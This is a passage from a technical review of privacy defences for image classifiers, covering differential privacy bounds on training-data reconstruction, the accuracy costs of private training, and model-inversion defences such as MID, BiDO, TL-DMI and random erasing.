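However, anyone with a few labelled photographs can tell the two classifiers apart, because only one of them recognises people. So g is close to 1 for every useful classifier, regardless of how its owner trained it, and the theorem gives no guarantee for any of them. It is better to ask how much the network reveals about one person, which involves 30 photographs rather than 30,000.

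### Treating a person as one record

The obvious remedy is to protect all of a person's photographs together. *Broadening Differential Privacy for Deep Learning Against Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for classes in general, and its lead author developed the idea in a doctoral dissertation, *Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Zhang, 2021). The dissertation explains that all of a person's photographs affect the model, so protecting one of them may not prevent a reconstruction. It defines privacy for a whole class and for a subclass, a smaller group within a class, and tests class-level training on Faces94, a face collection, and subclass-level training on MNIST.

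To protect a whole person with DP-SGD, the owner randomly samples people instead of photographs for each batch. The owner combines the gradients of all of each sampled person's photographs into one gradient and clips it to length C. The privacy accounting is then based on 1,000 people instead of 30,000 photographs.

If each step uses 1% of the data, a batch contains 300 photographs when the unit is a photograph, and their clipped gradients can add up to a length of 300C. When the unit is a person, the batch contains ten people, and the total cannot exceed 10C. The noise is σC in both cases, so at the same nominal budget the signal is up to 30 times weaker relative to the noise when the unit is a person. The owner can draw more people per step, but then each person takes part more often and the budget grows.

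Better engineering might reduce that loss. A face classifier also faces a limit that no engineering can remove, and it follows directly from the definition. Suppose the training data contain no photographs of Anna, although her name is on the list. The network then has nothing to connect her face with her name. Say it nevertheless labels a new photograph of her "Anna" one time in 1,000, like a random guess. If training is private at ε = 1 for a whole person, adding all her photographs can raise that chance to at most

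e¹ × 0.001 + δ,

or about 0.27%. To recognise her 80% of the time, ε would have to be at least ln(800), which is about 6.7. The real minimum is probably higher, because training teaches a network to avoid names that never occur in the data, so the starting chance is below one in 1,000.

The same inequality limits the attacker. Without Anna's photographs in the training data, a reconstruction matches her about one time in 1,000 by chance, and at ε = 1 including them can raise this to no more than 0.27%. The guarantee therefore prevents inversion, but it equally prevents the classifier from recognising her. A privacy budget large enough to allow 80% recognition also allows 80% attack accuracy, although the attack may do worse in practice.

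This also explains why Zhang and colleagues could use ε = 0.1 for digits but not for faces. For a person with 30 photographs, ε = 0.1 per photograph gives ε = 3 for the person. Under the same assumptions, with δ = 0.00001, the network could recognise her at most about 2.2% of the time, however the owner trained it. A digit with thousands of pictures has a group ε in the hundreds, so the limit has no effect.

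The obstacle arises only when a class represents a single person. In a model that predicts a disease from an X-ray, many patients contribute to each class, so the model can learn to predict the disease without any one of them. Recognisers that compare stored embeddings can also avoid the obstacle, because the owner can train the embedding network with person-level privacy on people who will never use the system. The network's parameters then don't encode the users' faces, but the stored embeddings need separate protection.

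## What differential privacy guarantees for a single image, and its price in accuracy

DP-SGD can hide what only one of a person's photographs shows, but not what they all have in common. This matters when the sensitive detail is in a single image, such as a scan with a tumour or a photograph with a licence plate in the background. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that private training provably prevents model inversion, which is broadly right for a single image but too strong for a face that appears in thirty photographs. Since 2022, several teams have worked out how much protection a given privacy budget provides for a single image.

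### An attacker who lacks only one image

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, consider an attacker who has the model's parameters, knows the training procedure and holds every training record except the target. Differential privacy in effect assumes the same attacker, because it compares two datasets that differ in one record. Few model owners will ever face such an attacker, but a defence that works against one also works against anyone who knows less.

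Against a linear or logistic regression, the attacker recovers the missing record exactly. Once training has converged, the gradients of all records add up to zero (ignoring any penalty on large weights), so the missing record's gradient is minus the sum of the others, which the attacker can compute. In these models a record's gradient is the record multiplied by the prediction error, and the gradient of the intercept is the error alone. A record (0.2, 0.7) with an error of 0.5 has the gradient (0.1, 0.35) and an intercept gradient of 0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives (0.2, 0.7). The attack works whether or not the model has overfitted.

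Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to do the inversion. The attacker adds an image of their own to the known records, trains a classifier exactly as the owner did, and saves the resulting parameters. The attacker repeats this thousands of times with different images, then trains the second network to predict the added image from the parameters. Given the parameters of the owner's classifier, that network reconstructs the missing record.

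The classifiers were small, with about 8,000 parameters and 10,000 images known to the attacker for MNIST digits, and about 55,000 parameters and 5,000 known images for CIFAR-10. Balle and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if it was closer to the target than the most similar image the attacker already had. Averaged over 1,000 targets, the squared error per pixel was 0.0089 on MNIST, against 0.0232 for the most similar known image, and 0.0049 on CIFAR-10, against 0.0291. The attack also worked without the parameters, using the logits the classifier gave for a few hundred images, with errors of 0.0110 on MNIST and 0.0198 on CIFAR-10.

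The attack also needed the random initial weights of the owner's network. Without them, the errors rose to 0.0695 and 0.0931, far worse than guessing the most similar known image, and on MNIST even five million practice classifiers did not help. Keeping the initial weights secret is therefore enough to stop this particular attack, but an owner who fine-tunes a published network cannot do this because its weights are already public.

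Balle and colleagues trained the classifiers using clipped gradients with added noise. This stopped the attack even at a large privacy budget, with a negligible loss of test accuracy. At small budgets the attack still produced realistic digits, but not the target ones.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, measured this with a stronger attack, in which the attacker also sees the noisy gradient of every training step. The attacker subtracts the gradients of the known records and searches for an image whose own gradients match what remains. The attack began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Model owners who want a meaningful guarantee usually choose an ε of 10 or less.

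### From a privacy budget to a chance of success

The failure of one attack proves little about the next, so Balle and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for all of them. Let κ be the best possible chance of guessing the target without looking at the model, where a guess counts if it falls within an error that the defender considers harmful. Let γ be the attacker's chance after studying the model. If training is ε-differentially private, then

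γ ≤ κ · e^ε.

To see why, suppose the owner trains without the target image. The model then contains nothing about it, and an attacker who studies the model succeeds with probability at most κ. Adding the image to the training set can raise the probability of any result, including a correct guess, by at most a factor of e^ε. The same reasoning gave the limit on how often a private classifier could recognise Anna.

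Hayes and colleagues give the example of a four-digit licence plate. Someone who knows nothing about it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. At ε = 4 the factor e^ε is about 55, so access to the model can raise that chance to at most 0.55%. At ε = 9.2 the factor reaches about 10,000, so the limit is about 100% and no longer rules anything out.

A membership inference attacker starts from a much better position, because there are only two possible answers. At ε = 4, the guarantee allows an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right to be right 98% of the time. The same budget therefore gives almost no protection to the fact that a photograph was in the training data. It protects the plate in the photograph well, because identifying four digits takes more than thirteen yes-or-no answers and the budget limits how much of that information the model can reveal.

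Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, make the same point with a lower limit on the attacker's mean squared error. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 2, an attacker may guess correctly 88% of the time whether an image was in the training set. But if the attacker estimates a hidden number between 0 and 100, and the estimates are right on average, their standard deviation is at least about 20. At ε = 4, that minimum falls to about 7. Torp and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind theoretical guarantees may be too optimistic for real attacks.

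How much a large budget protects depends on κ, which depends on what the attacker already knows. Balle and colleagues consider an attacker who knows only that the image is some point in a high-dimensional ball. For a small colour image of 12,288 numbers, with success defined as landing within half the ball's radius, κ is 0.5 to the power 12,288, and the limit would still be meaningful at ε = 8,000. But nearly all points in such a ball look like static, so a realistic attacker would rule them out. Inversion attackers search with an image generator, and the one Dionysiou and colleagues used described a face with 20 numbers. The same calculation with 20 numbers gives a κ of about one in a million, and the limit is meaningless at ε = 14.

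DP-SGD provides the weaker form of differential privacy, with the extra term δ, so the simple formula does not apply to it directly. Hayes and colleagues derived a tighter limit from the noise itself. They look for the set of training results that has a probability of at most κ without the target and the highest possible probability with it. When every training step uses all the images, this works out to

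γ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ),

where T is the number of steps, σ is the noise multiplier, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a probability. For ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001, √T/σ is about 0.93. If the attacker has narrowed the target down to ten candidates, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the sum is about −0.36, and the limit is 36%. The simple formula would give 5.5, which is no limit at all. The table applies the tighter formula to other cases.

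| Candidates | Blind guess | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 61% | 82% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 16% | 36% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.26% | 2.0% |

Real attacks come close to these limits. Hayes and colleagues gave an attacker the list of candidate images. The attacker computes the gradient each candidate would have produced at every step and picks the candidate that best matches the noisy remainder. Against a small digit classifier at ε = 4, with ten candidates and nearly every image taking part in every step, the attack succeeded about 32% of the time, compared with a limit of about 35%.

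When each step used a random 1% of the images, with the noise adjusted to keep ε at 4, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time against a limit of 20%. Two owners who report the same ε can therefore expose an image to quite different risks. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) derives another limit from Fano's inequality, a classical result on how well anyone can guess a hidden item from partial information.

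For a face classifier, these limits guarantee less than they seem to. In the theorems, the attacker already has Anna's other 29 photographs, so the limits cover only what the thirtieth adds, such as a new scar or the room behind her.

### Accuracy without public data

The standard tests for private image classifiers are CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) compare their method with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. DP-SGD reaches 56.8% test accuracy at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8, while ordinary training exceeds 95%. The 81.4% result comes from Google DeepMind (2022) and improved on the previous best of 71.7%.

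Most of that gain came from better engineering. One technique averages the gradients from 16 altered copies of each image before clipping, which gives a cleaner signal without using more of the privacy budget. Others include using larger batches and averaging the parameters over many training steps.

Rao and colleagues report much higher accuracy for their method, 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4. It protects the images but treats the labels as public, which might suit a face classifier whose list of names is not secret. During training, it replaces each image's scores with random ones centred near them, and the privacy analysis covers these random scores. However, the parameter updates also use the activations of earlier layers, which are computed from the original image without noise, so it is doubtful that the guarantee extends to an attacker who has the parameters.

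On ImageNet the accuracy loss is much larger. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) reached 38.1% accuracy at ε = 8, just below the best known result of 39.2%. A ResNet-50 trained without differential privacy gets about 76%. At each step, the method updates only the parameters with the largest gradients and stores the remaining gradients for later. Over many steps the stored signal builds up, while much of the stored noise cancels out.

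*Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) compares three ways of turning noisy gradients into updates under identical conditions. The best, DP-Muon, reached 27.3% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 24.6% for DP-SGD. Hudişteanu and colleagues list 32.4% for DP-SGD on the same type of network at the same ε, so other training choices can matter more than the update rule.

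### Accuracy with public pre-training

Model owners can recover much of the lost accuracy by training the network normally on public images, then fine-tuning it with DP-SGD on the private ones. The network already has useful features by then, so it has less to learn during the noisy steps. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of a network pre-trained on ImageNet, using 500 CIFAR-10 images. Test accuracy was 61.9% at ε = 1, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 91.3% at ε = 100, against 93.9% without differential privacy.

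Larger private datasets bring the results closer still. The table compares the from-scratch results at ε = 8 with the pre-trained ones from Hudişteanu and colleagues (CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100) and Google DeepMind (ImageNet).

| Test | Public pre-training images | Private, ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 81.4% | over 95% |
| ImageNet | none | 39.2% | about 76% |
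| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet | a Google-internal collection | 86.7% | 91% |

The 91% in the last row was the best non-private result in 2022, not the accuracy of the same network trained without privacy. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reports further accuracy records for private training on CIFAR-10 and on CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images, by training a small two-layer network on artificial embeddings.

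### Medical images, and who loses most

Pictures of frogs and lorries don't need privacy protection, so Mokhtari and colleagues repeated the experiment on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. They measured AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. In the table, "None" refers to a network that starts from fixed mathematical filters called wavelets, so it needs no public images.

| Images | Public pre-training images | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same network without privacy |
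|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | none | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Retinas | none | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Retinas | ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The last column understates the accuracy lost to privacy. The wavelet network loses only one or two hundredths at ε = 8, but it is weak even without privacy. The best non-private classifiers reach 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 0.95 on the retinas. The best private result on the chest X-rays, from a network pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, is 0.86 at ε = 1 and 0.89 at ε = 8.

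The techniques that had raised accuracy so much on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results on these medical images. Making several altered copies of each image generally helped the X-ray classifiers but made the retina classifiers slightly worse. A CLIP network, trained on captioned images from the web, classified CIFAR-10 very well without seeing any of its training images, but did no better than guessing on retina images. High accuracy on CIFAR-10 under differential privacy may therefore owe little to what a network learns from the private data.

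*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) covers five chest X-ray collections. Private networks trained from scratch scored between 50 and 57 at every privacy budget up to 9, and 50 seems to correspond to guessing. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet scored 61 to 79 at the largest budget, 9 to 15 points below their non-private versions.

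The guarantee in such studies usually covers one image. The X-ray collection used by Mokhtari and colleagues contains 224,316 images of 64,540 patients, about 3.5 per patient. An ε of 8 per image therefore becomes roughly 28 for a patient with the average number of images, which is a weak guarantee.

All these figures are averages over the test images, which can hide a heavy loss in a small group. Suppose a batch contains 1,024 photographs, and 51 of them, about one in twenty, show members of a minority whose faces the network has to learn from different features. Clipping limits each photograph's gradient to a length of C, so the minority's photographs can contribute at most 51C to learning those features, while the other 973 can contribute up to 973C to learning theirs. Training adds the same amount of noise to both, so the network is likely to lose the minority's features first. A drop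 of one point in overall accuracy could mean a drop of twenty points for that group.

Each class in a face classifier is a small group. The best evidence on faces still comes from the inversion tests, in which networks remained usefully accurate only with privacy budgets in the millions or with no stated budget.

### Whether the public data are really public

When a private classifier is pre-trained on public images, differential privacy gives no guarantee to the people in those images. Many of the strongest networks learned from billions of pictures collected from the web, which may include photographs that a friend posted or a website leaked. The model's owner can truthfully report ε = 8 for the patients in the private training data, but that bound does not cover the people in the pre-training images. Mokhtari and colleagues accept that legal or ethical reasons may rule out large uncurated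 collections in a real deployment.

They also describe an objection by Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini, the first two of whom are among their co-authors. In the usual experiments, the public images look much like the private ones, as when ImageNet is the public dataset and CIFAR-10 the private one. Hospitals may find no public collection that resembles their scans.

The privacy objection is more serious for some pre-training images than for others. Pre-training on photographs of lorries harms hardly anyone, but the most useful public images for a face recogniser are probably other people's faces, and an attack on the finished network might expose those people too. The problem is worse because the domain of the pre-training images has been found to matter more than the method of pre-training, so the owner gains most from images of the same sensitive kind as the private ones.

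An owner can avoid the problem by using no photographs of people. Mokhtari and colleagues also tested a network pre-trained on artificial images made by random processes, which did slightly worse than the best wavelet network on both medical tests. At ε = 8, going without public photographs lowered the best private AUC from 0.89 to 0.80 on chest X-rays and from 0.81 to 0.67 on retinal images.

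## Training the classifier to keep less of each image: MID, BiDO, transfer learning and random erasing

Since 2020, several teams have proposed training methods to protect the features that all of a person's photographs share, which DP-SGD leaves exposed. They reason that an attacker exploits the link between a classifier's images and its outputs, so a classifier whose outputs depend less on the images reveals less. Because these methods change the parameters, they should also hinder an attacker who has stolen the model.

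These defences make a classifier depend less on its images in two ways. MID and BiDO limit how much information the network's response to a photograph carries about that photograph. Transfer learning and random erasing limit how much information about the training photographs reaches the parameters. The difference matters for the experiments whose results cast doubt on the whole idea.

### MID: a penalty on information

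Wang and colleagues designed MID to protect whatever is typical of a person, including photographs that were never in the training data. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

minimise (average classification loss) + λ · I(X, Ŷ).

X is the image, Ŷ is the classifier's output, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The mutual information I(X, Ŷ) measures how much the output reveals about the image. It equals H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|X), the uncertainty about the output minus the uncertainty that remains once the image is known.

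A classifier that always correctly identifies which of four equally likely people is in a photograph reveals two bits of information per photograph. For 530 equally likely people, it reveals about nine bits, and no classifier can identify all of them reliably with less. The full list of scores can reveal much more, such as how closely the person resembles someone else or which way they are facing. Ideally, MID's penalty would remove this extra information and leave only the name. An attacker could still use the name, which is all that BREP-MI and LOKT need.

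Mutual information is too expensive to compute for a deep network, so Wang and colleagues limit a quantity that can't be smaller. They pick a hidden layer Z from which the network computes its output. The output cannot contain more information about the image than Z does, so I(X, Ŷ) ≤ I(X, Z), and a penalty on Z also caps the output. For each photograph, the network computes a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every number in Z, then draws the number at random. The penalty measures how far this distribution is from a fixed reference, normally the standard normal distribution. For a single number it is

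½ · (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

If Anna's photograph gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 2.32. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.9, it is 0.14. Training therefore favours imprecise values that are similar for all photographs, except where a precise value helps identify the person.

In Wang and colleagues' black-box tests on neural networks, MID mostly gave better-calibrated scores than differentially private training at the same level of protection. They also acknowledge that MID only improves the trade-off between accuracy and privacy and does not prevent inversion.

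### BiDO: a penalty and a reward

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* that penalising the dependence of outputs on images works directly against training, which has to create that dependence. They trained a face classifier with such a penalty, measuring dependence by constrained covariance instead of mutual information. When they raised the penalty's weight λ from 5 to 20, test accuracy fell from about 85% to about 0.15%, which is close to guessing among 1,000 people.

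Their own method, BiDO, acts on the activations of the hidden layers, the numbers that the network computes on the way from image to output. It minimises

L + λₓ · Σⱼ d(X, Zⱼ) − λᵧ · Σⱼ d(Zⱼ, Y),

where L is the ordinary classification loss, Zⱼ stands for the activations of hidden layer j, Y is the correct name, and d measures dependence. The term with λₓ penalises layers that retain much of the image. The term with λᵧ rewards layers that retain the name, so that the network doesn't discard what it needs for classification.

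BiDO's more effective version uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) for d:

HSIC(X, Z) = ‖ E[φ(X)ψ(Z)ᵀ] − E[φ(X)] · E[ψ(Z)]ᵀ ‖².

E is an average over images. φ and ψ turn images and activations into long lists of features, and the formula gives the squared size of the covariance between the two lists. With suitable features, this value is zero only if X and Z are independent.

Nobody has to write out the features, because a similarity score between pairs, called a kernel, is enough. For a batch of N photographs, the estimate is

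HSIC ≈ Tr(K H L H) / (N − 1)².

K holds the similarity of every pair of images, L holds the similarity of every pair of activations, and H subtracts the averages. Tr, the trace, sums the diagonal entries. The result is large when similar images also produce similar activations.

For a batch of two photographs, HSIC reduces to (1 − a)(1 − b), where a is the similarity of the images and b the similarity of their activations. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, HSIC is 0.56. If training makes the activations almost identical, so that b = 0.95, HSIC falls to 0.04.

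The names determine which photographs the network should treat alike. If both show Anna, the reward is always zero, and the penalty pushes their activations together. If one shows Anna and the other Bea, the reward is λᵧ · (1 − b), which grows as the activations move apart. λₓ is usually set to 0.05 and λᵧ to 0.5, so the reward is at least ten times as strong as the penalty when the photographs show different people.

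Peng and colleagues compared the defences on a VGG16 network trained on CelebA, with two white-box attacks.

| Defence | Test accuracy | KEDMI attack accuracy | Original generative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| MID | 78.7% | 69.6% | 15.7% |
| BiDO with HSIC | 80.4% | 46.5% | 6.5% |

MID lowered test accuracy by about seven and a half points and BiDO by just under six, and BiDO gave much more protection. However, removing BiDO's two terms in turn gave results that did not fit the paper's explanation well. The undefended network in this comparison had a test accuracy of 85.3% and a KEDMI attack accuracy of 62.7%. With only the penalty on images, the network learned nothing and its test accuracy was 0.8%. With only the reward for names, test accuracy was 64.7% and attack accuracy 27.5%. With both terms, test accuracy was 76.4% and attack accuracy 31.4%.

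The reward for names thus lowered attack accuracy on its own. Adding the penalty, which should provide the protection, raised test accuracy by almost twelve points and attack accuracy by four. Peng and colleagues attribute the reward-only network's low test accuracy to overfitting, so the penalty may mainly have helped the network generalise.

### TL-DMI: freezing the early layers

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2024) leave the training loss unchanged in *Model Inversion Robustness* and restrict which parameters are trained on the private photographs. Their method, TL-DMI, first trains the whole network on public images, such as ImageNet. It then freezes the early layers and trains only the later ones on the private faces. Most studies of inversion already start from a network pre-trained on public images, so the defence usually adds no work. Ho and colleagues also found that BiDO is sensitive to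 the values of λₓ and λᵧ, and TL-DMI avoids the search for suitable ones.

Ho and colleagues justify the choice of layers with Fisher information, which here measures how sharply a task's loss curves when a parameter changes. The higher it is, the more the parameter matters to the task. They averaged it over the parameters in each layer of a VGG16, once for classification and once for inversion. They used the ordinary loss on validation photographs for classification, and for inversion the distance between the network's features for a reconstruction and its average features for the targeted person's real photographs. The first few layers mattered for inversion but little for classification, where the last layers were important.

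This suggests that freezing the early layers will reduce accuracy only slightly. It is weaker evidence about privacy, because a layer can matter to the attack without storing private information. Early layers mostly detect edges and patches of colour, and an attacker's gradient has to pass through them whether they were trained on faces or on unrelated images.

The attack results are more convincing because Ho and colleagues compared networks of equal accuracy, and a less accurate network usually leaks less. To do this, they attacked versions of each network saved at several points during training. On a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, with test accuracy around 91%, PPA's attack accuracy was 91.7% when training on the private data updated all 11.7 million parameters. It was 22.4% when that training froze about a quarter of the parameters and updated only the last 8.9 million.

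TL-DMI had a smaller effect on older, lower-resolution attacks. On a VGG16 trained on CelebA, it lowered KEDMI's attack accuracy from 90.9% to 51.7%, while test accuracy fell from 89.0% to 83.4%. On a FaceNet64, it lowered attack accuracy only from 86.7% to 73.4%. Freezing too much of the VGG16 made it useless as a classifier. Ho and colleagues also combined TL-DMI with BiDO by applying BiDO's two terms to the unfrozen layers. This lowered attack accuracy from 46.2% with BiDO alone to 18.9%, and raised test accuracy from 80.4% to 82.2%.

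They also found that the defence tends to work better when the public images are less like the private ones, so the owner of a face classifier would do well to pre-train on objects instead of other people's faces.

### Random erasing and a narrower last layer

*Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes MIDRE, a defence that changes only the training images. MIDRE covers a square of each photograph with a uniform colour, the average pixel value of ImageNet, and picks a new size and position for the square each time the photograph is used in training. The square covers at least 10% of the photograph, and the model's owner sets the maximum. Covering 40% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph takes a square with sides of about 142 pixels, which can hide the eyes, nose and mouth at once. Random erasing was already a common way to help classifiers recognise partly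 hidden objects.

In one high-resolution test, erasing 40% of each photograph lowered attack accuracy from 88.7% to 27.8% and raised test accuracy by 1.8 points. At lower resolution, erasing 20% lowered test accuracy by 2.8 points and attack accuracy by 29 points in one set-up. In another, it lowered test accuracy by 3.9 points and attack accuracy by 15 points.

Tran and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the network never receives a whole face at once, so it encodes less about it, and the other is that the pictures it learned from differ from those the attacker wants. They plotted the activations of the network's second-to-last layer for whole photographs, erased photographs and reconstructions. Reconstructions from an undefended network lay among the whole photographs. Those from a network trained with MIDRE lay among the erased photographs, which only partly overlapped with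 the whole ones. The attack therefore recovered the features the network had learned to associate with Anna, which no longer quite matched her uncovered face.

Zhang and Lan, whose three co-authors include two of BiDO's developers, found that MIDRE and BiDO both make a classifier too confident about strangers' faces, so an attack can reach a high score before it gets near the target. TL-DMI did not have this effect. The overconfidence fits the mismatch explanation better than the idea of missing information.

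Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *CALoR*, narrow the last step of the classifier instead. A ResNet-152 normally computes one logit per person directly from 2,048 features. Their version first compresses the features to a much smaller number r, applies tanh, and computes the logits from the r results. To test whether such a bottleneck discards detail, they trained autoencoders on CelebA with different values of r. Smaller values gave worse reconstructions, until only the coarse structure of the face remained. But an autoencoder is trained to reproduce the image, while a classifier is trained to identify the person, so this shows little about how much of a person's likeness gets through a classifier's bottleneck.

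The tanh function protects in a different way, by shrinking the gradient the attacker uses. It flattens out for large inputs, and at an input of 3 its slope is only about 0.01. The function is reversible, so it removes no information and only makes the attacker's search harder.

### Three of the defences in one test

The figures so far come from different networks and attacks. Torp and colleagues trained ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub with MID, BiDO and TL-DMI under the same conditions, and attacked each with PPA and the newer IF-GMI. The last row shows an undefended network whose training they stopped early, to see the effect of lower accuracy alone.

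| Defence | Test accuracy | PPA attack accuracy | IF-GMI attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 98.7% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 93.7% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 42.0% |
| None, training stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 88.6% |

On this network, early stopping lowered PPA's attack accuracy by 25 points and test accuracy by four, while BiDO lowered attack accuracy by ten points and test accuracy by three. TL-DMI protected best against PPA, and its test accuracy was close to that of the early-stopped network, so it clearly did more than make the classifier worse. Against IF-GMI, MID protected slightly better than TL-DMI and lost four points less test accuracy. However, Torp and colleagues used a lower learning rate for MID on FaceScrub because it gave a stronger defence at similar accuracy.

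The ranking of these defences depends on the network. On a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, BiDO lowered PPA's attack accuracy from 90.1% to 53.0%, while MID lowered it only to 71.4%.

The classifiers lost more accuracy on CelebA, where Torp and colleagues used PPA to attack 75 randomly chosen people. They also added a version of TL-DMI that froze one fewer layer, because the usual version sometimes made the classifier too weak.

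| Defence | ResNet-152: test accuracy | ResNet-152: attack accuracy | ResNet-18: test accuracy | ResNet-18: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 49.7% | 85.9% | 63.4% |
| MID | 80.2% | 47.4% | 73.7% | 38.6% |
| BiDO | 74.7% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 14.6% |
| TL-DMI | 68.8% | 8.0% | 75.2% | 15.3% |
| TL-DMI, one layer fewer frozen | 81.4% | 28.1% | 83.1% | 32.4% |

BiDO lost 9 points of test accuracy on the larger network and 23 on the smaller one, while the usual form of TL-DMI lost 15 and 11. MID had the best trade-off between protection and test accuracy on FaceScrub, but it gave the ResNet-152 almost no protection on CelebA. The lighter version of TL-DMI had the best trade-off on CelebA, roughly halving attack accuracy on both networks while losing less than three points of test accuracy.

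### Effective defences that leave HSIC unchanged

Some of these defences clearly work, at least against standard attacks, but Torp and colleagues dispute that they work by reducing the dependence between images and activations. Their first experiment used Peng and colleagues' BiDO code to measure HSIC between the training images and the activations after each of the four main blocks of the FaceScrub networks. They added a variant of BiDO that doesn't reward the activations' dependence on identity labels and only slightly penalises their dependence on the images (λₓ = 0.001).

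| Network | PPA attack accuracy | HSIC, block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.2% | 71.7 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| MID | 39.1% | 71.5 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 62.0 |
| BiDO, usual settings | 78.0% | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| BiDO, penalty only | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 71.8 |

The estimator given earlier cannot exceed about 1 when similarities lie between 0 and 1, so these values must be on a different scale and are useful only for comparing networks. TL-DMI, the strongest defence against PPA, left HSIC unchanged. BiDO in its usual form increased the quantity it penalises. The ten-to-one reward for names probably explains this, because it pushes apart the activations of different people, and most pairs in a batch show different people.

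The variant of BiDO that did lower HSIC kept 94.0% test accuracy but gave hardly any protection. A ResNet-18 trained in the same way gave a similar result, with low HSIC in its first three blocks and an attack accuracy of 81.7%. The attack on these variants covered only 75 of the 530 people, but with attack accuracy around 80%, sampling error is too small to change the conclusion that they protect poorly.

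This is strong evidence against the BiDO paper's explanation of why its defence works, but much weaker evidence against the general idea that information matters, because HSIC appears to be a poor measure of information. In the variant network, HSIC rises from 9.3 after the third block to 71.8 after the fourth. But the fourth block computes its activations entirely from those of the third, so they cannot contain more information about the image.

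The kernel may be responsible. Peng and colleagues use one that scores similarity by the distance between two sets of activations relative to a fixed width, so a network can raise the score by making all its activations smaller. In the example with two photographs, dividing the activations by ten would raise their similarity from 0.3 to 0.988 and lower HSIC from 0.56 to about 0.01. The next layer could multiply them by ten again, and no information would be lost. Torp and colleagues did not test whether their network did this, though they note that BiDO relies on an estimate of HSIC.

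Peng and colleagues could therefore reply that a better measure than HSIC might still confirm their principle, but they could not easily defend HSIC itself, since lowering it did not protect the training data. Wang and colleagues have a better reply, because MID limits an estimate of mutual information at a layer just before the output, and the experiment did not measure mutual information. MID is also the only defence in the table that both protected well and lowered HSIC in the last block.

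Ho and colleagues could answer that HSIC doesn't test their claim, which is that fewer parameters hold private information when fewer learn from private data. For the frozen layers, that is true by construction. HSIC measures how strongly a layer's activations depend on the input image, and that dependence can be as strong in a layer trained on lorries as in one trained on faces. Torp and colleagues suggest that the information Ho and colleagues had in mind may have been the patterns that classifiers can use but people can't make out. Torp and colleagues regard those patterns as the real source of the protection.

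### A network that memorises and still resists

In the second experiment, the one with shuffled names, a ResNet-152 that had only memorised its training labels resisted inversion. A ResNet-18 did too, with a FaceNet distance of 1.251 against 0.781 for a normally trained network. After the shuffle, the label "Anna" covers photographs of many different people, so no face is the right answer and attack accuracy is meaningless. Torp and colleagues therefore report only distances.

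Memorising photographs is therefore not enough to make a network vulnerable to PPA, and neither is the amount of information in its output. The shuffled network predicts the labels of its training photographs almost without error. With 530 possible labels, each prediction carries about nine bits, the same as for an ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier is vulnerable because its output depends on features that all of Anna's photographs share.

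However, PPA is a poor test of whether memorised photographs are safe, because it searches for one face that fits a label, and the shuffled network has no such face to find. An attack on single records might do better, such as the one Balle and colleagues used to recover a missing image from a network's parameters. The experiment also doesn't show whether memorisation makes a network more vulnerable when it has also learned what people look like.

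The papers that proposed these defences can also be defended on the ground that they never gave memorisation as the cause. Wang and colleagues set out to protect photographs outside the training data as well. Torp and colleagues acknowledge that Ho and colleagues do not claim that the relevant information is memorised. The experiment corrects a common assumption about privacy more than it corrects these papers.

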